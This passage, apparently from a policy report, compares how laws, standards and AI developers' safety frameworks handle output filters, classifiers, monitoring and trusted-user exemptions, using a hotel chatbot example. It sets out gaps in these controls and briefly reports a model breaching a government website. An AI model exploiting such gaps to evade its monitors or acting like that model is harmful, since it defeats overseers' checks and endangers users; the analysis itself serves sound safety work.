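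Some of the ten guardrails could lead an organization to install an output control. Guardrail 4 covers testing against clear acceptance criteria and monitoring after deployment. If a retailer's criteria prohibited its assistant from revealing a customer's address, the company might add a filter for personal data after a failed test. Under Guardrail 2, an organization sets up "a system of controls" against the risks it has identified. But a company could adopt all ten guardrails, document its decisions and still deliver every answer unchecked if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

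The standard was voluntary and created no new legal duties. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now labels it "no longer in use". The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* replaced it in October 2025 and extended the audience from deployers to include developers. It condensed the ten guardrails into six essential practices: decide who is accountable, plan for impacts, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The current version, the Centre's *Essential AI practices*, is also guidance and not law.

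After the change, "guardrails" took on its technical meaning. In its longer guide for governance and technical staff, the National AI Centre describes guardrails that make a system refuse certain tasks, and warns that they are unlikely to cover every misuse. It lists "dynamic guardrails" among the ways for people to intervene when new capabilities emerge. It also mentions input and output filters that developers may combine with a model, but gives no detailed instructions for building or testing them. It asks organizations to monitor their models for leaks of personal and sensitive information, which comes close to an output control but does not necessarily stop a leak.

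Australia had also proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The law firm White & Case thought, in *Australia launches new AI guidance*, that the new voluntary guidance put the proposal in doubt. The government then dropped it in its National AI Plan, although the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that the plan left room for revision as new risks appeared.

The revision came within a year. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory rules and a new AI safety regulator on November 10, 2026, after an OpenAI model breached a government website. The rules would apply to developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments, incident reports, third-party evaluations,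 and security controls during development and deployment. An output filter might qualify as one of those controls, but the list does not mention it. In early December the measures were still plans, and neither the old guardrails nor the new announcement created a legal duty to filter a chatbot's answers.

### ISO and ETSI standards

Australia's guidance draws on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization. The National AI Centre describes an AI management system as the overall set of policies, objectives and processes for developing and deploying AI. The standard is voluntary, and organizations can seek certification of their management systems against it.

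The standard's annex of controls includes testing AI systems, monitoring them in operation and recording event logs. An organization selects the controls that suit its risks and explains its choices. The standard does not prescribe an output filter or a pass rate, so a customer cannot tell from a certificate whether the organization checks its chatbot's replies. To find out, the customer needs the organization's list of selected controls and probably its test results.

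ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI models and systems, is also voluntary. It treats outputs much as NIST's overlays do. Developers evaluate whether answers could help someone reconstruct hidden parts of a model or its training data, and operators analyze logs for unexpected behavior. The standard sets no pass rate for harmful or false answers. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to an honest user is also largely outside its scope.

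### Prescribing a technique, a result or a process

The table compares what each text prescribes for outputs.

| Text | Who it applies to | Force in December 2026 | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 5.1 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | A result without a number; filtering is one example |
| EU Code, Measure 1.4 | Signatories with general-purpose models | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Safeguards against infringing outputs, by a method the provider chooses |
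| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | Binding law | A result: detectable, machine-readable marks |
| China's Interim Measures, Article 14 | Providers of services to the public | Binding, in force | Action after discovering illegal content |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of services to the public | Recommended, in effect | Numerical results; a technique for models on devices |
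| China's labeling measures | Online services that generate or distribute content | Binding, in force | Techniques: visible or audible labels and metadata |
| Australia's ten guardrails | Organizations that chose to adopt them | Replaced in October 2025 | Processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that choose to adopt it | Voluntary, open to certification | Processes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organizations that choose to adopt it | Voluntary | Security measures and monitoring |

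A rule that prescribes a technique is easy to understand and inspect. An assessor can confirm that a phone has a keyword filter and that the company updates it every week. Such a rule also helps small companies, which may not be able to run large tests of their own. Rules of this kind suit output encoding particularly well, because correct encoding works every time.

Classifiers are less dependable, and a company can pass the inspection with a poor one. Techniques also go out of date. A law requiring keyword filters in 2022 would have committed companies to a method that guard models now outperform on many kinds of text. Another drawback of the EU's abandoned measure on overfitting was that it directed effort to training, when checking the finished text might have served copyright holders equally well.

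When a rule prescribes a result, providers can choose the cheapest or best method and improve it without waiting for the law to change. The EU Code encourages this, stating that alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art. A regulator can also compare companies by their numerical results if they take the same test. Under GB/T 45654-2025, companies' question banks can differ, so a company that scores 93% may perform worse than one that scores 91%.

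Choosing a pass rate is also difficult. A rate of 90% may be tolerable for mildly biased answers, but one correct answer about building a weapon could do great harm. A test of 1,000 questions cannot show that a model is safe enough against such rare and severe dangers. The EU's "sufficiently robust" standard can be stricter where the stakes are higher, but a provider cannot be sure in advance whether it has done enough.

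A duty to prevent bad outputs can also encourage companies to block too much. A critique in Tech Policy Press raised this concern about the EU's draft overfitting measure, comparing it to the "upload filters" that critics feared from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large platforms responsible for what users post. A company that faces penalties for infringing text, but none for withholding a lawful parody, will tend to withhold the parody. GB/T 45654-2025 partly addresses this problem by limiting unnecessary refusals, though the limit would need to apply to filters as well.

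ISO/IEC 42001 and Australia's guardrails set out processes, which suit organizations whose uses of AI vary widely. A warehouse that uses AI to forecast its stock does not need a hate speech filter, and a process lets it decide this and record why. The weakness is that the organization sets its own level of acceptable risk. Good records can help after an accident by showing who decided to leave a chatbot unfiltered, but they do not protect the person who received the answer.

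A rule can combine a required technique with a required result. The EU Code already does this for security against model theft. It lists specific measures and lets a signatory depart from many of them only if its alternatives achieve the same objectives. A similar rule for outputs could require a filter by default but exempt a provider that showed equally low rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals without one. Providers with and without filters would have to take the same test on the finished service, which none of these texts yet requires.

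## Output controls in AI developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models also set rules for themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and describes the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

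Unlike the security catalogs, these policies base their requirements on what a model can do. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon needs no filter for weapons advice, but once tests suggest that it could help, the developer needs a filter or some other adequate safeguard. OWASP's advice on encoding applies to any chatbot, however weak its model.

Companies wrote the frameworks voluntarily, but some now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

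### Three current frameworks

The three best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table covers only misuse by people, because checks on answers to users matter most there.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
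| Misuse in scope | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| What triggers safeguards | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | "High" capability | A "Critical Capability Level" |
| Checks on outputs | Classifiers, in the company's own plan | One option among several | One option among several |
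| Must checks run in real time? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Evidence of adequacy | A "strong argument" | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case |

Anthropic is the most specific about the technique. Its lower threshold for weapons covers models that can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For these models, the company promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Those classifiers screened prompts and answers, and Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The promise defines the minimum by reference to this earlier system and gives no error rate, so a reader has to find Anthropic's test results to learn how high the minimum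 is.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if the model could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a small pool, perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic then extends equally strong protections to more kinds of use. Two further thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. For research automation, Anthropic plans to use monitoring rather than filtering, by logging all critical AI development work inside the company and using AI to search the logs for problems.

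The policy does not specify when the classifiers must run. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic described real-time filters that would update an answer's score as the model generated each token. Slower monitoring would follow, in which a model that needs little compute would scan the text and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. In its current industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic accepts "restrictions on model behavior, and/or measures for quickly detecting and acting on" violations. A developer that caught misuse fast enough could follow that wording without filtering any answer before delivery.

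The recommendations also set a standard of evidence, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model does not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that its safeguards are hard to circumvent reliably. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research center, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The classifiers are part of Anthropic's own plan, so they do not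 depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method for testing its chemical and biological classifiers that would find at least as much as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal with an automated system, after comparing it with bounties run between April and September. Better testing makes the company more likely to find a flaw before an attacker does, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

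### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge safeguards

OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also while developing a Critical one. Its examples of safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring use and limiting access to trusted people. An output filter would fit this approach, but OpenAI could decide that other safeguards are enough.

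OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair as far as outsiders are concerned, because the phrase gives two reviewers no way to settle a disagreement about whether a filter sufficiently minimizes a risk.

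On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code of Practice. It has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach, does not include manipulation among its tracked categories. Readers therefore need both documents to know which harms OpenAI's safeguards address.

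Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further mitigation. Earlier versions of the framework listed safety training, misuse filtering and misuse detection as examples of safeguards. They also called for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level, so the presence of a filter does not show that a model has reached one.

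Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports this addition but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### Checks on released models

Developers describe a model's safeguards in a system card, a document that also reports the model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards and is available to anyone. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

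Fable has the blocking classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic puts on all its recent frontier models. It also has new classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and work that would speed up frontier AI development. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires only some of these classifiers, and it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

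Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the new classifiers detect a query on a restricted topic, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Because the query's topic can determine which model answers, this is at least partly an input control. The switch makes a false positive less harmful, since a student with a harmless security question still gets a reply from the weaker model. It also limits the benefit to an attacker, because Fable's performance on cyber tasks falls to about the level of Opus 4.8.

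Anthropic said that it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of sessions with mistaken ones. Security engineers presumably triggered the safeguards far more often than novelists did.

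Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold (CB-1) but not the higher one (CB-2). The company held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. Because the model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for those tasks and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some benign work. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

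Small changes in a classifier's policy can matter as much as its accuracy. According to its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Programmers checking their own product have its source code, while outsiders often have only the binary. The rule uses the type of code as a rough clue to who is asking. It will be wrong about some people, such as a defender who has to examine a supplier's closed software.

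The thresholds are less definite than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's November decision that its newest model had not reached CB-2, but asks what test result would have changed that decision. If people outside the company don't know the answer, they can't predict when the stronger safeguards will apply.

### Exemptions for trusted users

A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question, and a filter applied only to the text may be unable to distinguish them. Anthropic's planned protections therefore include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", under which the company checks customers in advance and then relaxes the filter for those it trusts.

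Mythos is the main example. When Anthropic released version 5.1, life scientists could apply for access through a verification program, and a similar program for cybersecurity was to follow. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published by Anthropic on November 9, invites applications to both. Anthropic also offers some of the capability without individual vetting through Claude Security, an enterprise product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the less restricted model but can use it only for the product's purpose.

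On December 8, Anthropic announced new safeguards against research into breaking widely used cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, they apply to every customer, including those in the cyber verification program. The company expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but warns that they may block legitimate mathematics in fields such as number theory.

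Exemptions reduce false positives for the people most affected by them. However, a vetting team that approves the wrong organization may give it access to a whole subject until somebody notices, whereas a classifier error lets through one forbidden answer. Monitoring therefore matters more for exempt customers than for ordinary ones.

### Monitoring by the model itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a new form of monitoring that Anthropic introduced that year. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the case, and whether it refused. It gives its reason in one sentence. The assessment needs little computation because the model has already processed the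 conversation.

Like other monitoring, the assessment comes too late to block the response. Zhang and colleagues credit it with improving the company's other classifiers and revealing large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They report that, at a 1% false positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels as potentially harmful.

Self-assessment is expected to improve as models do, since the model that wrote the answer also judges it. But the shared failures that NIST's attack taxonomy warns of seem especially likely when one model does both. Anthropic uses self-assessment as only one of several layers.

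### A narrow list of harms

Frontier frameworks cover far fewer problems than a security catalog. Anthropic limits its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research. For example, a chatbot that reveals one customer's address causes a privacy breach, which OWASP and NIST address directly but which falls far short of any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

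Generated code shows the difference most clearly because both kinds of document cover it. OWASP addresses the risk that a browser or shell will execute generated text inside the deployer's own application, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind address the risk that a person will obtain working attack code and use it against someone else. A filter for attack programs could let a simple script tag through, and an encoder would leave an attack program readable to the person who asked for it.

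A deployer that buys access to a model with strong safeguards against weapons-related misuse still needs its own output controls. The developer's classifiers were built for rare and extreme requests, but most customer service failures involve ordinary ones.

### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed outside assessment dates from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded a reason and, where there was one, a supporting quotation.

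Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal by copying one another.

Output filters fall under risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. Stelling and colleagues class them as "deployment measures" against misuse, together with safety training and usage monitoring. Risk treatment also includes measures that protect the model from theft or provide positive evidence that it is safe, so the 21% does not measure filters alone.

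The assessors wanted a measurable pair of conditions, such as a promise that once a model passes a particular weapons test, its filter will stop at least 99% of forbidden answers in a particular attack test. An outsider could then check whether the developer had kept its promise. Instead, companies tended to promise that they would develop mitigations, and often left important decisions to their own discretion with phrases such as "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined risk tolerance, it is hard to judge whether a filter is good enough.

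Scoring involves judgment, and the criteria build on a framework that SaferAI had itself proposed. The assessment also measures whether a company has made a commitment, not how well its safeguards work, so a developer with an excellent filter could score badly if it had committed to little. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Since the assessment, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the version from April 2025.

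### Who can filter an open model

All these filters depend on the developer running the model. They do not cover open-weight models, because people download the weights (the numbers that training produced) and run the models on their own machines.

Ansari distinguishes four roles: the model's developer, the deployer, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. The table applies those roles to output controls.

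| Role | If the developer serves the model | If others run the downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains refusals, filters every answer and monitors accounts | Trains refusals and can publish a guard model, but cannot make anyone use it |
| Deployer | Adds checks to the developer's | Decides whether there are any output checks |
| Fine-tuner | Can change the model only as far as the developer allows | Can weaken or remove trained refusals |
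| End user | Cannot switch off the developer's filter | Is bound by the deployer's checks, unless the user is also the deployer |

The main limit of output controls is that they depend on the operator of a system wanting to restrict its users. A bank that runs an open model for its customers has good reason to filter the answers, and can do so as thoroughly as Anthropic does. A person who downloads the same model to do harm is both operator and user, and has no reason to install a filter.

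Anthropic treats the theft of its weights as part of the same problem as misuse of its products because a thief would have the model without the classifiers. For an open model, protection has to come from what the model can do, how the developer trained it, and the decision to publish it.

Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models in use, grouped as monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated commercial technology for 15 of them as already in production, which means only that a major provider runs it. The favorable results hold against users of low to medium capability and assume that the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two.

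Cloud companies could fill part of the gap, because many people rent the computers they use to run open models. Ansari discusses proposals for these companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. But checking individual requests would intrude on privacy far more than checking who has rented a large cluster to train a model, and it would miss anyone whose own hardware can run the model.

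## Where the definitions and scopes differ

The frameworks use "guardrail", "filter" and "mitigation" for controls that differ in what they check for, where they are placed and which organization has to run them. The table compares eight frameworks, using the entry in each that is closest to an output control. One of these entries, Output Filtering (AAT-27), comes from the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026). The Secure Controls Framework is a general catalog of security and privacy controls that companies use to track many laws and standards at once.

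| Entry | Where the control sits | What it looks for | Do input checks count? | Does refusal training count? | Who runs it | What happens on a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, SI-15 | Between a listed program and the display | Anything other than expected content | No, SI-10 covers them | No | The organization | Withhold the content and alert monitoring tools |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile, MG-3.2-005 | Input or output | Inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content | Yes | No | Left to the organizations involved | Flag it |
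| OWASP, Improper Output Handling | Between the model and another program | Text that the program could execute | No | No | The application's developer | Encode, clean or reject it |
| MITRE ATLAS, AML.M0020 | Several points between users, tools and model | Malicious code, sensitive data, unsupported claims, policy violations, unsafe tool requests | Yes | No, AML.M0022 covers it | Not assigned | Block, modify or reroute it, and log the decision |
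| Secure Controls Framework, AAT-27 | Not specified | Inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal or violent content | Yes, on its wording | Yes, on its wording | The organization | Not specified |
| EU Code, Measure 5.1 | The provider's choice | Whatever could contribute to a systemic risk | Yes | Yes, as another mitigation | The model's provider | Not specified |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | A test of the model before any filter | 31 listed risks | No, a separate duty | Yes | The provider of the service | The answer counts against the pass rate |
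| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Around the model | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Yes, alongside output checks | Not in place of classifiers | Anthropic | Not specified; current products block |

A company whose only guardrail is a check on prompts could claim to follow four of these entries (NIST's profile, ATLAS, AAT-27 and the EU Code). Its customers might reasonably assume that it also checks outputs.

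AAT-27 is titled Output Filtering, but its text calls for mechanisms that prevent an AI system "from generating" five kinds of content. Read strictly, that requires a technique such as refusal training, because a filter on finished text acts only after generation.

MITRE treats training differently in two of its catalogs. ATLAS has separate entries for training a model, giving it instructions and placing guardrails around it, and recommends combining them. *CWE-1426*, an entry in MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses, describes products that do not adequately validate a generative model's output, and suggests using good and bad examples during training as one remedy. Such training may make bad outputs rarer, but it does not add validation to the product. The entry also says that developers may rely on input filtering and model alignment more than their effectiveness justifies.

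### One reply with four problems

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's AI assistant to cancel a booking. The assistant's reply contains another guest's phone number, a script tag, and a made-up policy that the hotel refunds every cancellation in full. The assistant also calls the payment tool to send the guest $240.

The next table shows whether each entry calls for a check on these four things. If another entry in the same document covers the problem, the table lists that entry.

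| Entry | Phone number | Script tag | Invented refund rule | Payment call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SI-15 | If the hotel specifies it | If the hotel specifies it (see also SI-10) | If the hotel specifies it | If the hotel specifies it (see also SI-10) |
| Generative AI Profile, MG-3.2-005 | No (see MP-4.1-009) | No | Yes | No |
| OWASP, Improper Output Handling | No (see Sensitive Information Disclosure) | Yes | No (see Misinformation) | Its form only (see Excessive Agency) |
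| MITRE ATLAS, AML.M0020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure Controls Framework, AAT-27 | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU Code, Measure 5.1 | No | No | No | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes, as a privacy risk | No | Only for certain services | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | No | No | No |

SI-15 could cover all four problems or none, because the hotel decides what counts as expected content. The hotel could specify that replies contain no contact details except the guest's own, that they contain no code, and that both payments and statements about refunds match the cancellation policy. If it specified only that replies must not be abusive, this reply would pass.

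The MITRE ATLAS entry has the widest scope. Its current wording, dated July 31, 2026, covers not only filtering between the model and the user but also checks on retrieved documents, tool requests and whether factual claims are supported. ATLAS lists these as examples of what a guardrail can do and does not require an organization to adopt all of them. An organization with only a word filter could therefore cite the same entry as one that checks everything.

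Neither the EU Code nor Anthropic's policy requires any of the checks, which is reasonable because they address threats to society rather than errors such as a wrong refund. The Chinese standard includes invasion of privacy among its 31 risks, but its pass rate is based on sampled test questions, so a model could pass and still reveal this phone number later.

A hotel that wanted to catch everything would need more than one tool. Pattern matching would find the phone number, but the software would need the booking record to determine that it belonged to someone else. Output encoding would neutralize the script tag, and a grounding check could compare the refund rule with the hotel's real policy.

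The payment call is the hardest to catch because the booking exists, the guest paid $240, and the call would pass schema validation. To stop it, the hotel needs a rule in the payment system that checks whether the booking is refundable. If the assistant calls the tool before the hotel's software examines the text, a filter could block the false statement only after the money has been sent.

### People, programs and actions

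Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who or what will receive the output. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* is written for companies that build on its cloud. It presents guardrails as a way to reduce harmful, biased or incorrect answers to users, with a fallback action that lets the application continue when the model returns such an answer. The recipient here is a person who could be hurt or misled by what the text means.

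Like OWASP, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* tells developers how to protect the programs that receive the text, rather than the people who read it. A browser needs protection from the hotel's script tag, which is meaningless to most guests, but not from the invented refund rule.

Both kinds of guidance are sound, but a developer who reads only one will probably build only one kind of control. CWE-1426 combines the two, since it covers whether outputs comply with a product's "security, content, or privacy policy". That definition would include at least the phone number, the script tag and the refund rule, if the hotel's policy addressed them.

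The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats output guardrails and training with human feedback as separate defenses. It pairs guardrails mainly with prompt injection and attempts to get round a model's rules, and pairs human feedback and changes to the training data with hallucination and bias. Under this scheme, the invented refund rule is mostly a training problem, whereas ATLAS addresses it with a guardrail that compares the reply with a trusted source.

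The text of a tool call may not show whether the call is safe. One ATLAS mitigation (AML.M0030) restricts an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered the model's context. For example, if the hotel's assistant has just read an email from a stranger, the system might hold a payment call that it would otherwise allow, even though the call itself could be identical. This control is hard to classify as either an input or an output control, because an input triggers it but it holds back an output.

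Another mitigation (AML.M0029) requires a person to approve an agent's action in advance. MITRE ATLAS acknowledges that approvals take time and suggests matching the level of oversight to the action's consequences. A small refund might need little oversight, while a serious action might need approval from several people. Content filter settings, by contrast, rarely depend on how much money is at stake.

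### Timing and responsibility

SI-15 combines prevention with monitoring, while ATLAS separates them. ATLAS guardrails evaluate outputs and actions before anyone sees them or any program executes them, and logging has its own entry (AML.M0024). The guardrail entry does, however, list post-deployment monitoring as a stage where guardrails can apply.

How much the timing matters depends on whether the hotel can undo the harm. The script may run as soon as the page loads, and the hotel cannot take back a guest's number once another guest has read it, so checks for either have to act before delivery. After a false refund rule is delivered, the hotel can still send the guest a correction or honor the promise. It may also be able to recover the payment, though less reliably.

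Monitoring can also help find the cause, since the same invented rule in 40 conversations suggests an outdated document or a fault in the assistant's instructions. A filter that blocked all 40 replies without recording them would protect the guests but leave the cause unfixed. MITRE ATLAS therefore advises organizations to log guardrail decisions and use the failures they observe to improve their policies, tests and training.

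The documents differ on who is responsible for the controls. The EU Code and Anthropic's policy put the duty on the model's provider, while OWASP's advice is for whoever builds the application. ATLAS describes the controls without assigning them to anyone.

The provider cannot run most of the checks the hotel needs because it does not know the cancellation policy, which guest owns which phone number, or how the hotel's page handles the generated text. It could offer a personal data filter, but one that masked every phone number would also remove the front desk's. The hotel is poorly equipped to build a classifier for biological weapons and cannot see inside the provider's. It makes sense for each to run the checks for which it has the information. The hotel could mistakenly assume that a commitment to filter outputs in the provider's framework covers refunds.

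### What crosswalks lose

A crosswalk matches the entries of one document with those of another, as in the mappings from OWASP's 2026 list to other frameworks. A company that has met one standard can use a crosswalk to see how much of a second standard it has probably met.

The Secure Controls Framework's crosswalk to NIST's Generative AI Profile uses a method from NIST IR 8477 that treats requirements as sets. Two requirements can be equal, intersect, or have no relationship, or one can be a subset of the other. Each match also has a strength score of up to 10. Six of the matches show how much of a requirement's content can be lost in the mapping.

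| NIST's action | Match in the Secure Controls Framework | Relationship and strength | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters (MG-3.2-005) | Output Filtering (AAT-27) | Equal, 10 | The use of a filter, and the option of checking inputs |
| Human moderation (MG-3.2-008) | Human Moderation (AAT-27.1) | Equal, 10 | Review where models perform poorly |
| Filters and other controls on third-party AI (MG-3.1-001) | Adequate Protections (AAT-02.3) | Subset, 10 | Any mention of filters |
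| Regular review of guardrails (MS-2.5-006) | AI governance (AAT-01) | Subset, 10 | Any mention of guardrails |
| Privacy filters on outputs (MS-2.2-002) | De-identification (DCH-23) and two other controls | Intersects, 5 | Personal data in generated replies |
| Real-time monitoring of generated content (MG-3.2-006) | Security event analysis (MON-01.2) and alerts about logging failures (MON-05.1) | Intersects, 5 | What makes a reply suspicious |

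The "equal" matches are the most surprising. NIST's action on human moderation includes settings where AI models perform poorly, but the matching control assigns staff to review content for "alignment with culturally accepted norms". A reviewer following that control would have no reason to question the hotel's refund rule, because a generous refund offends no one.

A "subset" match can be logically correct but is easy to misuse. NIST's action on third-party AI falls within the broader duty to have adequate protections, but a company could have no output filter and still satisfy an auditor that its protections for third-party AI are adequate, just as a building with sprinklers but no smoke alarm could pass a fire inspection. This is true even though the match has a strength score of 10.

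The crosswalk matches privacy filters to de-identification, which is a different kind of control. The Secure Controls Framework defines de-identification as removing personal data from datasets, and SI-19 in SP 800-53 has the same focus. The hotel cannot remove guests' phone numbers from its booking system because it needs them there. It needs to check whether a number in a reply belongs to the guest who is reading it. The crosswalk's other two matches for this action cover identifying data sources and fact-checking, so neither would help.

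The controls matched to real-time monitoring have a similar gap. One alerts staff, at any hour, when the processing of event logs fails, but the hotel's logs could work all night while recording leaked phone numbers. The other uses an automated tool to analyze security events, which might catch the leaks, but only if somebody had configured it to examine the content of replies.

Errors multiply when people follow a chain of links. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same isn't true of intersections. NIST's action on analyzing outputs for harmful content (MG-2.2-005) intersects with AAT-27, which supposedly equals NIST's action on content filters. Someone who followed both links and ignored the labels could conclude that a company that analyzes its outputs every month has a content filter. FINOS's mapping of separate input and output controls to one ATLAS entry could lead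 to the same mistake.

Notes in the Secure Controls Framework crosswalk show that its editors corrected several matches that had pointed to the wrong control, including one for privacy filters and one for reviewing generated code. Any company that had copied the earlier version into its compliance software would need to make the same corrections there. The ATLAS guardrail entry has a similar error. Its link labeled as telemetry logging carries the identifier AML.M0021, which belongs to guidelines for models, instead of AML.M0024. A person would probably notice the mismatch, but a program that matched identifiers would record the wrong control.

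The crosswalk gives the type and strength of every relationship. For some NIST actions it states that no applicable control exists, which is more useful than listing a weak match. Most of the distortion happens later, when a spreadsheet or dashboard reduces an entry such as "intersects, 5" to a check mark.

The hotel could easily end up in this position if it installs a guard model that catches abusive and false replies, records AAT-27 as met, and uses the "equal" match to claim NIST's content filter as well. The claim would be fair, but the hotel's web page would still run the script. If the hotel instead followed OWASP's entry on improper output handling and encoded every reply, the script would appear as harmless text, but the page would still show the other guest's phone number.

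### One shared definition or several

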